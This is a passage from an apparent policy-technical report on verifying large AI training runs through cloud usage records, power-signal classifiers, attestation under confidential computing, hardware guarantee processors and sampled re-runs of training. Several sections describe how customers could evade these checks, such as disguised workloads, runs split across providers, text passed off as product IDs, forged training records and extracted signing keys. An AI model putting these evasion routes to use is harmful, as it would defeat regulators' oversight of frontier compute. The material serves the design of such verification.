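| Workload | Chip activity | Traffic between servers | Storage and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | High and steady for weeks, with short dips in each step | Regular exchanges among the same servers | Large checkpoints, little internet traffic |
| Inference | Varies with demand, and memory is often busier than the matrix units | Mostly within small groups of servers | Many requests and replies |
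| Reinforcement learning | Alternates between generation and training, or differs between two groups of chips | New weights go out after each update | Checkpoints, but few outside users |
| Recommender training | Memory and network busier than the matrix units | Frequent all-to-all exchanges | Heavy reading of user records |
| Scientific simulation | Often 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | Often between neighbours in a grid | Results written at intervals |

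Heim and colleagues expect pre-training to stand out for its scale, steady utilization, regular communication and lack of outside traffic. They also expect low-precision arithmetic to distinguish AI from most scientific computing. The patterns for reinforcement learning and recommenders follow from how those systems work, and there is much less evidence that a classifier can rely on them.

A lack of outside users can help distinguish reinforcement learning from inference, but the volume of internet traffic is a poor way to detect those users. If 4,096 H100s served the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model at 10% utilization, they would generate about 500,000 tokens per second, which is only 2 megabytes of text per second. Regular deliveries of new weights, of 800 gigabytes each, would be a better sign of reinforcement learning.

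A traditional recommender stores huge tables with a row of numbers for every user and product. It looks up a few rows for each example and does little arithmetic on them, so it should be easy to distinguish from a language model. Newer recommenders built like language models may be harder to distinguish. If a customer claims the US exception for recommender systems, the provider can therefore use the records to catch a crude lie, but probably not to confirm a true claim.

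Heim and colleagues suggest that providers go about classification in this order:

1. List the cluster types on offer that could efficiently train a frontier model. For most providers the list will be short.
2. Run known workloads on each type and record their patterns. Providers with similar hardware could share this work.
3. Set simple thresholds or train a classifier, and test it on the recorded data.
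4. Ask each large customer what it plans to run, compare the answer with the classifier's result, and follow up where they disagree or the classifier is unsure.

The customer's declaration in the last step makes the task much easier, because checking whether a usage pattern fits a declared use, such as "inference for a shopping chatbot", takes less evidence than identifying the work without a declaration.

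### How well classifiers do

Much of the earlier evidence comes from supercomputers with cooperative users. On the MIT Supercloud Dataset of more than 3,000 accelerator workloads, classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers usually ran the labelled jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups, and that an error rate of 5% may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

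Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rated workload classification as ready to use with cooperative customers, but said that nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. That criticism was fair at the time but is now out of date.

Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, reading nine basic counters once per second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Each run was labeled as training (867 runs), inference (352) or other work (185), such as simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They chose basic counters because reading them doesn't slow down the customer's job. A more detailed profiler used in another study increased running time by at least 1,200%.

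The study's classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. These rates apply to 30-second recordings, and a 90-day rental contains 259,200 of them. A single chip running only inference would therefore set off about 7,900 false alarms over the rental. A provider would have to look at how flags build up over many chips and days, and the study doesn't establish an error rate for that.

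Rahman and Tajdari played both evader and defender for five rounds to test whether disguised training could get past a classifier. The evader changed how busy the chips looked, imitated other work or mixed training with inference, and the defender then retrained the classifier. New disguises often worked at first, and a classifier trained only on ordinary work missed some of them completely. After being trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught that kind every time.

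A real customer might invent a disguise the provider hasn't seen, so the researchers also trained the classifier on all but one of the disguises and tested it on the one left out. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% when the evader had no access to the classifier. The hardest disguises came from an evader who knew exactly how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Its accuracy on those ranged from 43% to 87%, and including them lowers the average to 92.2%.

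These results are encouraging, but no machine in the study had more than eight GPUs. Larger jobs may be easier to recognize, since their servers have to communicate constantly, and the study's own disguised jobs on several GPUs were almost always caught. But a frontier developer could put far more effort into disguising its jobs than two researchers could. The training runs also included no category for reinforcement learning.

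A bigger problem for rented clusters is that the classifier needs accurate readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the host's operating system. On bare metal, the customer does control it and could send the provider false numbers. Their results therefore apply best to managed services, where the provider runs the software that reads the counters.

They also argue that training can't escape detection forever because it takes three times as much computation per token as inference. That ratio is correct, but the provider doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed, so high energy use could just mean more users.

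### Sensors outside the customer's control

A sensor on the power supply avoids false readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and measured the current ten million times per second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on.

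Training was easiest to recognize by the weight update at the end of each step, when the chip mostly waits for memory and draws less power. The researchers made sure every training recording contained a complete update. In a frontier run with steps of about five seconds, a five-second recording could fail to include a complete update, so a provider would need to record for longer.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule specifically for detecting the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. They tested only one chip, and putting a probe on each of thousands would be expensive.

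A single meter for a whole building would be much cheaper. In synchronous training, the building's power draw rises and falls with every training step, because the chips draw less while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect this rhythm. Because its frequency drifts as chips heat up or slow down, the method divides a five-minute recording into short pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searches for the slowly changing sequence of frequencies with the greatest total strength.

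When the operator hid nothing, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took only two readings per second. Of the eight disguises tested, only very irregular scheduling worked well. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but after a full day the method still caught 87% of the runs that used it. In a small test, training on such an irregular schedule took 93% more compute to reach the same quality.

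All the building-level data came from a simulation, so the percentages could be quite different at a real site. Inference in regular batches could also trigger a false alarm, and batteries installed to protect the electricity grid could smooth out the rhythm. The search covered rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, but the invented run in the first section, with steps of almost five seconds, has a rhythm of about 0.2 cycles per second. A verifier would have to search a wider range to detect it.

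This paper is consistent with the same researchers' finding that power is a poor measure of compute, because a power meter may well show that training is happening in a building while giving little idea of how much compute the training uses.

### A useful usage report

Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record both the total compute and the rate at which a customer could use it, since someone who moves a run from one provider to the next may never reach a high total anywhere. A report built on that principle could be quite short:

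| Field | Why it belongs in the report |
|---|---|
| Customer, ultimate parent and any company it works for | Links subsidiaries and clients |
| Chip type, number, site and owner | Prevents double counting when one provider rents chips from another |
| Dates, chip-hours and most chips used at once | Gives the maximum total and the rate |
| Estimated FLOP as a range, with the method and number format | Shows whether the estimate comes from bills or counters |
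| Declared use, including any recomputation | Gives the verifier something to check |
| Result of classification, with its error rate | Separates a suspicion from a finding |
| Sustained traffic to other data centers | Helps to find split runs |

The report should leave out code, data, prompts and raw counter readings.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a provider could open a record when a customer's chips could have performed 10²⁴ FLOP at their 16-bit peak, which takes about 281,000 H100-hours. It would send a report at ten times that amount, about 2.8 million H100-hours. A customer below this second level can't have crossed the threshold at that provider using 16-bit arithmetic. The provider should halve both figures for customers who use 8-bit arithmetic.

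The natural recipient of a provider's reports is the authority that enforces the compute threshold. Heim and colleagues would let regulators request summaries, while providers would keep the detailed records unless an investigation or court case required them. Limiting access this way makes sense because most reports will describe legal work.

The detailed records are cheap to store. Nine counters read every second on 4,096 chips for 90 days produce about 290 billion readings, or 1.1 terabytes at four bytes each, which is less than one checkpoint of a large model. Since a model may not appear until months after its training, a provider could reasonably keep the readings for a year after the rental ends and the summaries for several years. Keeping the readings longer would mainly increase the harm from a leak.

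### Joining reports from several providers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists work split among several accounts or providers as an unsolved problem for classification, and the 2026 experiments do little to solve it. A customer can split a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP evenly between two providers and keep each half below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Heim and colleagues thought that splitting would be impractical, because a threshold just above the largest existing models would force a customer to find more than ten providers, but frontier models have since far exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

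The simplest solution is for every provider to report to one authority, which adds up the totals for each ultimate parent company. The authority would then know a great deal about every provider's business, although the providers would learn nothing about each other's.

Providers could instead calculate a customer's total without revealing their own figures to anybody. Suppose three of them supplied 4, 3 and 5 units of compute, with 10²⁴ FLOP to the unit. Each splits its figure into three random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

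| Provider | Real figure | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 6 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of parts received | | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The providers publish only the sums in the last row, which add up to 12 units, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This total is over the threshold, so the authority can ask for the individual reports. A real system would use very large random numbers so that the parts revealed nothing. Two providers could still work out the third's figure by cooperating, and the method fails if a provider lies or the customer uses a different front company with each provider.

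A total also doesn't show that the work belonged to one run. To check this, the authority could compare when data left one site with when it arrived at another. Even if the exchanges were too small to stand out at either site, matching amounts at the same moments would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

### Privacy and commercial objections

Customers may object that usage records reveal too much even without content. Rahman and Tajdari reply that basic counters show only physical effects, not what a model is learning. This answer is good for readings taken once per second but weaker for faster sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's design, its weights and users' text. A provider that installs a faster sensor should process the signal locally and immediately, keep the classification and delete the recording.

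Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A provider can see from the records when a customer starts a large run, how many chips it uses and how efficiently it trains. SpaceXAI could learn all of this about Anthropic, which is both its customer and its rival. Reporting FLOP as a range would hide some of this information from the authority, but not from the provider. The contract would have to bar the provider from sharing the records with its model developers.

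Foreign customers also worry that their records may end up with another country's government. Heim and colleagues note that European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. They suggest that if the customer's country is an ally, providers report to its government, which then shares an agreed part of the records. Customers could still move to countries that require no reporting, so the scheme needs wide international support to work well.

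The cost seems easier to justify because few customers rent millions of accelerator-hours and providers already collect most of the data. Mistakes could do more harm, so a provider should ask the customer to explain a suspicious pattern before reporting it.

Finally, a provider may not want to find a problem, because some cloud companies own shares in the developers they serve and others depend on one customer for much of their revenue. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme in such cases. An authority could also compare the provider's reports with the electricity company's meter readings, which would at least reveal if a large cluster was running when the provider had reported it idle.

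## Using attestation to prove what ran on a rented chip

A retailer that trains only a recommender system can't prove it with usage records. Attestation comes closer, because it provides a signed statement that identifies the chip and the software running on it. The signing key is held in hardware, so the verifier has to trust the chip's maker instead of the customer.

Chipmakers developed attestation for customers who distrust their provider and want to check a rented server before loading secret data onto it. Using attestation to check on the customer involves the same steps but is harder, because it is much easier to test whether software has been altered than whether it only trains a recommendation system.

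### From a key in the chip to a signed reply

On Nvidia's accelerators, attestation works roughly like this:

1. A key in the chip. Nvidia burns a private signing key into each accelerator during manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the server. A certificate from Nvidia lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
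2. Measurements at start-up. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes. The accelerator loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and records its hash. The server's processor separately measures the customer's VM.
3. A fresh challenge. The verifier sends a random number, called a nonce. Without it, a customer could run approved software once, save the signed reply and present it again for months.
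4. A signed reply. The hardware signs a report containing the nonce, the measurements and settings such as whether its protections are on.
5. Comparison. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, then compares each measurement with a known-good value. Nvidia supplies these values for its firmware, but the parties have to agree on them for the customer's own software.

Software starts in stages, so the processor can combine the fingerprints as it goes:

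**new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next component)**

A program that starts later can add to this record but can't remove anything from it, so malicious software that the processor measured before running can't erase the evidence that it ran.

The accelerator's report covers its firmware and settings. The training program appears only in the processor's measurement of the VM, so the verifier needs both reports. Intel offers a service that checks the processor's evidence and forwards the accelerator's evidence to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns no result at all.

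Relying on Nvidia is a bigger problem when the verifier is a government that distrusts American companies. A 2025 security study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

### What current accelerators can protect

Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the hypervisor and the provider's operating system. Without this isolation, the hypervisor could change the program after it was measured at start-up, and the measurement would no longer show what ran. Running programs in such an environment is called confidential computing. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate the VM on the processor, and Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to the accelerators. The driver in the VM and the firmware on the accelerator set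 up a shared secret key at start-up and use it to encrypt what they send each other.

Blackwell added encryption between accelerators, and Rubin extends the protected group from eight accelerators to a whole rack:

| Generation | Largest protected group | NVLink traffic within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, such as the H100 | 8 accelerators in one server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, such as the B200 | 8 accelerators in one VM | Encrypted |
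| Rubin, in the Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 accelerators in one rack | Encrypted |

The first two rows come from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an Nvidia white paper. It describes modes for one accelerator and for up to eight, but none for a whole 72-accelerator Blackwell rack, the kind of machine OpenAI used to train Astra. Nvidia claims rack-wide protection for Rubin on its product page but gives no measurements there. VentureBeat names AMD's Helios rack as an alternative.

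Cloud companies already rent out some of this technology. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered VMs with protected processors, and that Microsoft had recently added Nvidia accelerators in confidential mode. Nvidia says Apple will use the technology on Google Cloud to run its AI models. Nvidia also advertises "confidential bare metal", in which a developer operates and verifies a dedicated server itself, without having to trust its supplier.

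Attestation may have a large gap in its coverage of other makers' chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, from elsiejang1's personal blog, says Google's TPUs don't yet support confidential computing. If this weak source is right, this kind of attestation can't cover the TPUs that Anthropic rents.

### How much confidential computing slows the work

Encryption barely affects the arithmetic, but it slows the commands and data moving to and from the accelerator. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same server with confidential computing on and off. Both sets of runs used VMs, so the measured losses are in addition to any slowdown from the hypervisor.

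Asad and Grunseid found two separate delays. The first occurs each time the processor launches a kernel on the accelerator, which took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. A program that generates text may launch about 180 kernels per step, so the delay adds about 2.2 milliseconds to each step. In a synthetic test that launched the kernels one by one, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection as without it. Recording all the kernels in advance and launching them together reduced the slowdown to 4%.

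The second delay comes from encrypting the traffic between accelerators, and better software can't remove it. The paper reports that collective operations lose about 10% of their bandwidth, but its all-reduce speeds, 185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it, imply a loss of nearly 16%.

These are the measured losses on real hardware:

| Work | Hardware | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Running Qwen2.5-72B, with software adapted to confidential mode | One B200 | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
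| Running Qwen3-8B, with standard software | One B200 | 34–39% of throughput |
| Running MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | About 3% of throughput, or 14% when answers are short |
| Running Qwen3.5-397B | A B300 server | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |
| Running Mistral-7B | One H100 | About 21% more delay |
| Running Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 27–30% more delay |
| Training a dense 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | Steps 13% longer |
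| Training the same model in 8-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | Steps 24% longer |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters | Eight B200s | Steps 11% longer |

The B200 results are from Asad and Grunseid, whose employer, Confidential.ai, presumably benefits if the losses look small. The B300 result is from Nvidia, which advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, though only two of the 14 settings in its table reached 98%. The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

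For training, Asad and Grunseid's summary gives a loss of 10% to 13%, but this leaves out the 24% loss for 8-bit arithmetic, which developers use for much of their training. But 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit on this server even without protection, so a better-tuned run might lose a different amount. If steps take 13% longer, a 90-day run on 20,480 accelerators takes almost 12 more days and uses about 5.8 million more accelerator-hours. Few customers would accept that delay just to make a verifier's job easier.

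Lee and colleagues reported far larger losses. When they tested data parallelism on four accelerators, protection made each step 8.7 times as long on average. But they emulated the protection with their own encryption programs, because Nvidia hadn't released the necessary drivers, and they validated the emulation only on a single H100. The B200 measurements are a better guide for one server, although they cover tensor and expert parallelism instead of data parallelism. Lee and colleagues' finding that a few large encrypted messages add less overhead than many small ones probably still applies. When they combined about 145 transfers per step into nine, encryption overhead fell by 90%.

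Confidential mode has a more serious weakness when servers exchange data, as they must in a frontier run. It blocks the direct path between the network card and the accelerator's memory, so data must pass through the processor. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across servers, but they found that the encrypted path to the processor carried only about 10 gigabytes per second per accelerator, compared with 50 for a 400 Gb/s network card. Using more processor threads didn't help.

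At that speed, the gradient exchange calculated in the section on networks, 12.4 gigabytes per accelerator, would take at least 1.2 seconds instead of 0.25. If only the first quarter of a second overlapped with computation, each step would be about 17% longer. Expert parallelism would slow down more, because its exchanges are harder to overlap with computation. A newer standard called TDISP could restore the direct path by bringing the network card into the protected environment, but the hardware and drivers weren't available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

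Neither Nvidia's documents nor these studies mention a large training run under confidential computing. The largest training test used eight accelerators. A developer could have done a larger run without announcing it, but Nvidia would have good reason to advertise one, and its customer examples are about protecting and running finished models. It's safest to treat confidential training at frontier scale as untested.

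### A retailer with 5,000 H100s

Take the Chinese retailer that rents 5,000 H100s in Europe and says it trains only a recommender system. The chips are in 625 servers of eight. To support the claim with attestation, the retailer and the verifier could proceed as follows:

1. The retailer gives its source code to an inspector whom both sides trust. The inspector confirms that the program trains a model to rank products, builds a complete VM image from the code and publishes the image's hash. The image includes the operating system and the driver, but no remote login and no way to load other programs.
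2. Every server starts this image in confidential mode.
3. The verifier sends each server a different nonce, and checks the reports from its processor and its eight accelerators.
4. The verifier repeats the challenge at random moments during the rental. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so the retailer could otherwise pass the test and then restart the servers with something else.

The program can also cover the time between challenges. At start-up, it creates a temporary key inside the protected memory and includes the public half in its first report. It then uses the key to sign a short message every minute. Restarting the VM destroys the key, so the verifier would notice any restart.

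If everything matches, the verifier has good evidence that 5,000 genuine H100s were assigned to VMs running the inspected program. This evidence is much stronger than a classifier's prediction from power readings.

Nearly all of attestation's value comes from inspecting the software image, because a hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. Suppose the image contained only Linux, Nvidia's driver and PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training neural networks. Every measurement would match, but the verifier would learn almost nothing, since PyTorch can train a chatbot as easily as a recommender. The image has to be restricted so that it can't train anything other than what the customer declared.

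That restriction is inconvenient for the retailer, whose engineers may change their code every day. Each change produces a new hash and requires another inspection. A practical compromise would be to inspect a fixed outer program that lets engineers adjust certain settings, such as the number of layers, within limits and reports the settings they chose.

Even a careful inspection of the program can't establish what the data represent. A modern recommender may predict the next product number in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token number. If the retailer made its 100,000 product numbers stand for pieces of words instead, the inspected program would train a language model and every measurement would still match. The program could check the numbers against the shop's catalogue or let the inspector look at random samples. Either would make cheating harder, but the retailer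 could still disguise text as shopping histories.

The retailer could also reuse the weights in a system that the US exception doesn't cover, and attestation during training can't show what happens afterwards. To prevent this, the training program could encrypt the finished weights so that only another approved program on an attested chip could decrypt them. The retailer would then have to run its recommender under the same scheme for as long as it used the model.

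An attacker could also exploit a flaw in the inspected program to take it over after start-up, which wouldn't change the start-up measurements. Attestation covers only the chips that respond to the challenge. The retailer might have 3,000 more at another provider, and the verifier could find them only by accounting for every chip.

### Hiding the work while proving something about it

Confidential computing also removes some of the evidence that providers use today. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that activity counters could reveal what a program is doing, so Nvidia disables them in full confidential mode. Nvidia also limits the server's remote-management system to basic information about the card's health. A customer who turns on confidential mode for good reasons still deprives the provider of the most useful records for estimating compute.

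Power and network readings are still available, but they may look different. Asad and Grunseid found that accelerators drew slightly less power in confidential mode because they spent more time waiting, so a classifier trained on ordinary power readings might need retraining. Nvidia has a development mode that keeps the encryption and turns the counters back on, but a customer with valuable secrets is unlikely to accept it for a whole run.

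The proposed solution is to have the hardware sign a limited statement about the workload. An inspected monitoring program runs inside the protected environment, where it has access to the workload, and releases only the answer to a question agreed in advance.

Suppose the retailer's 5,000 H100s run for 90 days at 10% utilization. Together they perform about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 6.2 × 10²¹ per server. The monitor on each server can't use the hardware counters, so it calculates the number of operations from the sizes of the matrices in the training program. Each monitor sends its encrypted total to a separate program, which also runs in a protected environment. That program checks the attestation of all 625 servers, adds up the totals and signs a single statement that these chips ran the approved program for 90 days and performed less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can pass this statement to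 a regulator without seeing the retailer's code, data, weights or exact total.

The questions have to be fixed in the contract. If the provider could keep asking about new limits, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range.

Much of the technology for attestation exists, but it needs more development before a regulator could rely on it. Ansari rates attestation of AI workloads for governance as still requiring research and development, partly in the belief that confidential computing can't yet cover several accelerators at once. Nvidia's eight-accelerator Hopper mode is now generally available, so that belief is out of date. The rating still seems right for frontier training, because eight accelerators are a tiny part of a frontier cluster.

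### Putting the monitor in separate hardware

A monitor in the customer's VM depends on the chipmaker's closed firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a separate chip with a published design that rival governments could inspect. The paper calls the system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

The extra chip, called a guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and everything else. It can access all data and instructions going into and out of the accelerator, and parts of the accelerator's internal state. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips and their memory. If someone tries to open it, a self-contained circuit erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign statements. The circuit could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses.

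Guarantee processors can authenticate one another, so they can combine their records into a claim about a whole cluster, for example that training a model took fewer than a stated number of FLOP. They could also encrypt weights so that only certain other devices could use them. This would help with the retailer's weights but not with its data, because the guarantee processor could not distinguish text disguised as product numbers from real product numbers.

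Petrie and colleagues also describe using the processor to enforce rules. It could stop a large run from continuing without a license, or block the accelerator if the owner doesn't install updates every three months. Depending on the design, the owner alone or a group of governments could set the rules. Enforcement is much harder to agree on than verification, since a country that buys these chips may not want foreign governments to be able to switch them off.

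FlexHEGs belong to a wider group of proposals called hardware-enabled mechanisms. Ansari compares three ways to count a chip's operations:

- Spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop part of it when a permitted amount of computation runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. But the blocks would have no shared enclosure to protect them.
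- Use a guarantee processor. One enclosure is easier to protect, but the whole system fails if someone gets past it.
- Adapt the counters that accelerators already have. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can reach them.

Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules with cooperative providers, and enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between countries. This split makes sense because a commercial cloud company has much less to gain from breaking into its own chips than a government that suspects its rivals of doing the same.

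Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Ansari cites an assessment that no working prototypes of on-chip metering exist. Ansari's paper also includes an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If development started in early 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

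Nobody has published how much a guarantee processor would slow training. All of the accelerator's traffic would pass through the processor, and a delay of a few microseconds can matter in expert parallelism.

### When the verifier distrusts the provider

Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some of these protections. Nvidia's white paper lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that confidential mode isn't designed to stop. How much this matters depends on whom the verifier suspects.

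A customer who uses rented chips over the internet can't attach a probe to them. Attestation is therefore good evidence of what ran on the chips, even if the customer is dishonest, as long as the provider is honest and keeps strangers out of the building.

A dishonest provider is a much harder case, because it can take a server to a laboratory and work on it for weeks. If it extracted the signing keys, it could produce genuine-looking reports for the approved program while the accelerators trained something else. This is especially worrying for the verifier if the customer secretly controls the data center, because the provider and customer would then both want the deception to succeed. Customers' secrets face a similar risk. Confidential computing could make it much harder for a curious administrator at SpaceXAI to read Anthropic's weights, but it offers less protection against a determined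 attack by a company with physical access to the machines.

Attestation of a distrusted provider's chips therefore also needs physical checks. Inspectors can seal the servers, install cameras, compare serial numbers and remove a few randomly chosen chips to examine. Ansari argues that they should aim to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. That standard is sensible for a large cluster because every accelerator has its own key. A provider might have to break into thousands of accelerators to fake the retailer's whole cluster, and each break-in could leave traces that an inspector would find.

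## Re-running samples of the work and accounting for every chip

Attestation works only while the keys inside the chips stay secret, and some chips may not support it. A verifier can also check the work directly by repeating part of the training and comparing the result with the customer's records. Repeating a whole frontier run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier can repeat only samples.

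A matching sample is evidence about only one training run. To find out what else the customer's chips did, the verifier needs a list of the chips and an explanation of how each one was used over time.

### From a chip's log to a repeated segment

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a procedure that combines both kinds of check. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

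1. The chips keep a log. Firmware on every accelerator occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a fingerprint of it, which is a hash like those used in attestation.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, a record from which somebody else can repeat parts of the run. It contains checkpoints, the training data in order, the code and the settings.
3. Inspectors read the logs of randomly chosen chips. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the transcript of a run in which those weights occurred.
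4. The verifier repeats some segments. A segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints. The verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the data listed in the transcript, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
5. Authorities track who owns the chips, so that nobody can quietly collect a large number of them outside the system.

The log makes it hard to invent a training history afterwards, because the transcript has to match fingerprints that the chips stored during the run. Such logging would need new firmware from the chipmakers. On today's chips, a customer can get part of the same effect by sending the verifier a hash of every checkpoint as soon as it is saved. The customer can't replace a checkpoint later without being caught. But unlike a log on the chip, these hashes don't prove that any chip was training those weights at the time.

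### How many segments to repeat

Suppose the hypothetical run with 400 billion parameters has a transcript of 10,000 equal segments. Each covers 125 steps, or about ten minutes of work for its 20,480 accelerators. If the verifier picks segments at random, then:

**chance of finding a false segment = 1 − (1 − share of false segments)^(segments repeated)**

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier repeats 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. Those 300 segments make up 3% of the computation. Rarer falsehoods cost much more to find:

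| False segments out of 10,000 | Segments to repeat for a 95% chance | Share of the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 300 | 3% |
| 10 | About 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a customer who lied about a substantial part of a run, but it can easily miss a single bad batch of data.

Repeating even 3% of this run would take 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The original cluster could do that in two days, but a verifier with only 128 accelerators, enough for one copy of the model, would need almost eleven months. Renting makes this easier, because the verifier could rent the same cluster for two days after the customer leaves.

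Storing the checkpoints is harder, because 10,000 of them at 4.8 terabytes each take up 48 petabytes. If the customer kept only every hundredth one, it would have to repeat about two thirds of the run just to recreate the starting points for 300 random segments.

The 95% also depends on the customer committing to the whole transcript before it learns which segments the verifier will pick. Each segment must begin with the exact weights that ended the previous one, and the first must begin with random weights or a model that the customer has declared. Above all, the verifier has to recognize a false segment after repeating it. If it recognizes only half of them, the chance in the example falls from 95% to 78%. If the customer can forge segments that always pass, the chance is zero however many the verifier repeats.

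### Honest runs that don't match

Re-running a segment of training rarely gives exactly the same weights, even if the developer reported it honestly. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between chips and even between runs on the same chip.

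A verifier can allow for this by setting a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give the usual measure:

**error = distance between the repeated and recorded weights / average distance that the two moved during the segment**

If the weights moved 100 units in both cases and ended 2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed limit, so a forger only has to get close enough to the honest result to stay under that limit.

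The method has had this weakness since Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model show that they had trained it, and to let a developer check work done by computers it didn't trust. Their verifier could save computation by repeating only the training segments in which the weights changed most. They argued that working backwards from the finished weights to a believable training history would take at least as much computation as the training itself.

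Other researchers soon found ways to forge records with less computation. In the experiments of *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), forged records usually reproduced with smaller errors than honest ones. A stricter tolerance can't solve that, because it would reject honest customers first. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) analyses why forgeries can pass with less computation than honest training takes.

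A regulator faces a harder opponent than the one Jia and colleagues considered. Someone who falsely claims to own a model wants to avoid the cost of training it, but a developer hiding what went into its model has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend much more on forging the training record.

### Tying the transcript to the data

Choi and colleagues set out to prove which data produced a model, which they call proof-of-training-data. One known forgery alters training examples so that the next update pushes the weights in a chosen direction. To do this, the forger has to know what the weights will be when the model reaches those examples. Choi and colleagues prevent it by deriving the run's random seed from the data:

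**seed = hash(hashes of all training examples, a number chosen by the developer)**

The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the forger changes one letter in one example, the order of the entire dataset changes, and the altered example ends up in a different place.

The second defence relies on models' short-lived memorization of recent training data. The verifier measures how much lower the loss is on an example from the transcript than on text that the developer held back from training. This difference is normally largest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example. The pattern is missing if the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the data. Testing 1% of the examples in every segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as training, so the verifier can check the whole run this way and reserve the compute-intensive re-runs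 for suspicious segments.

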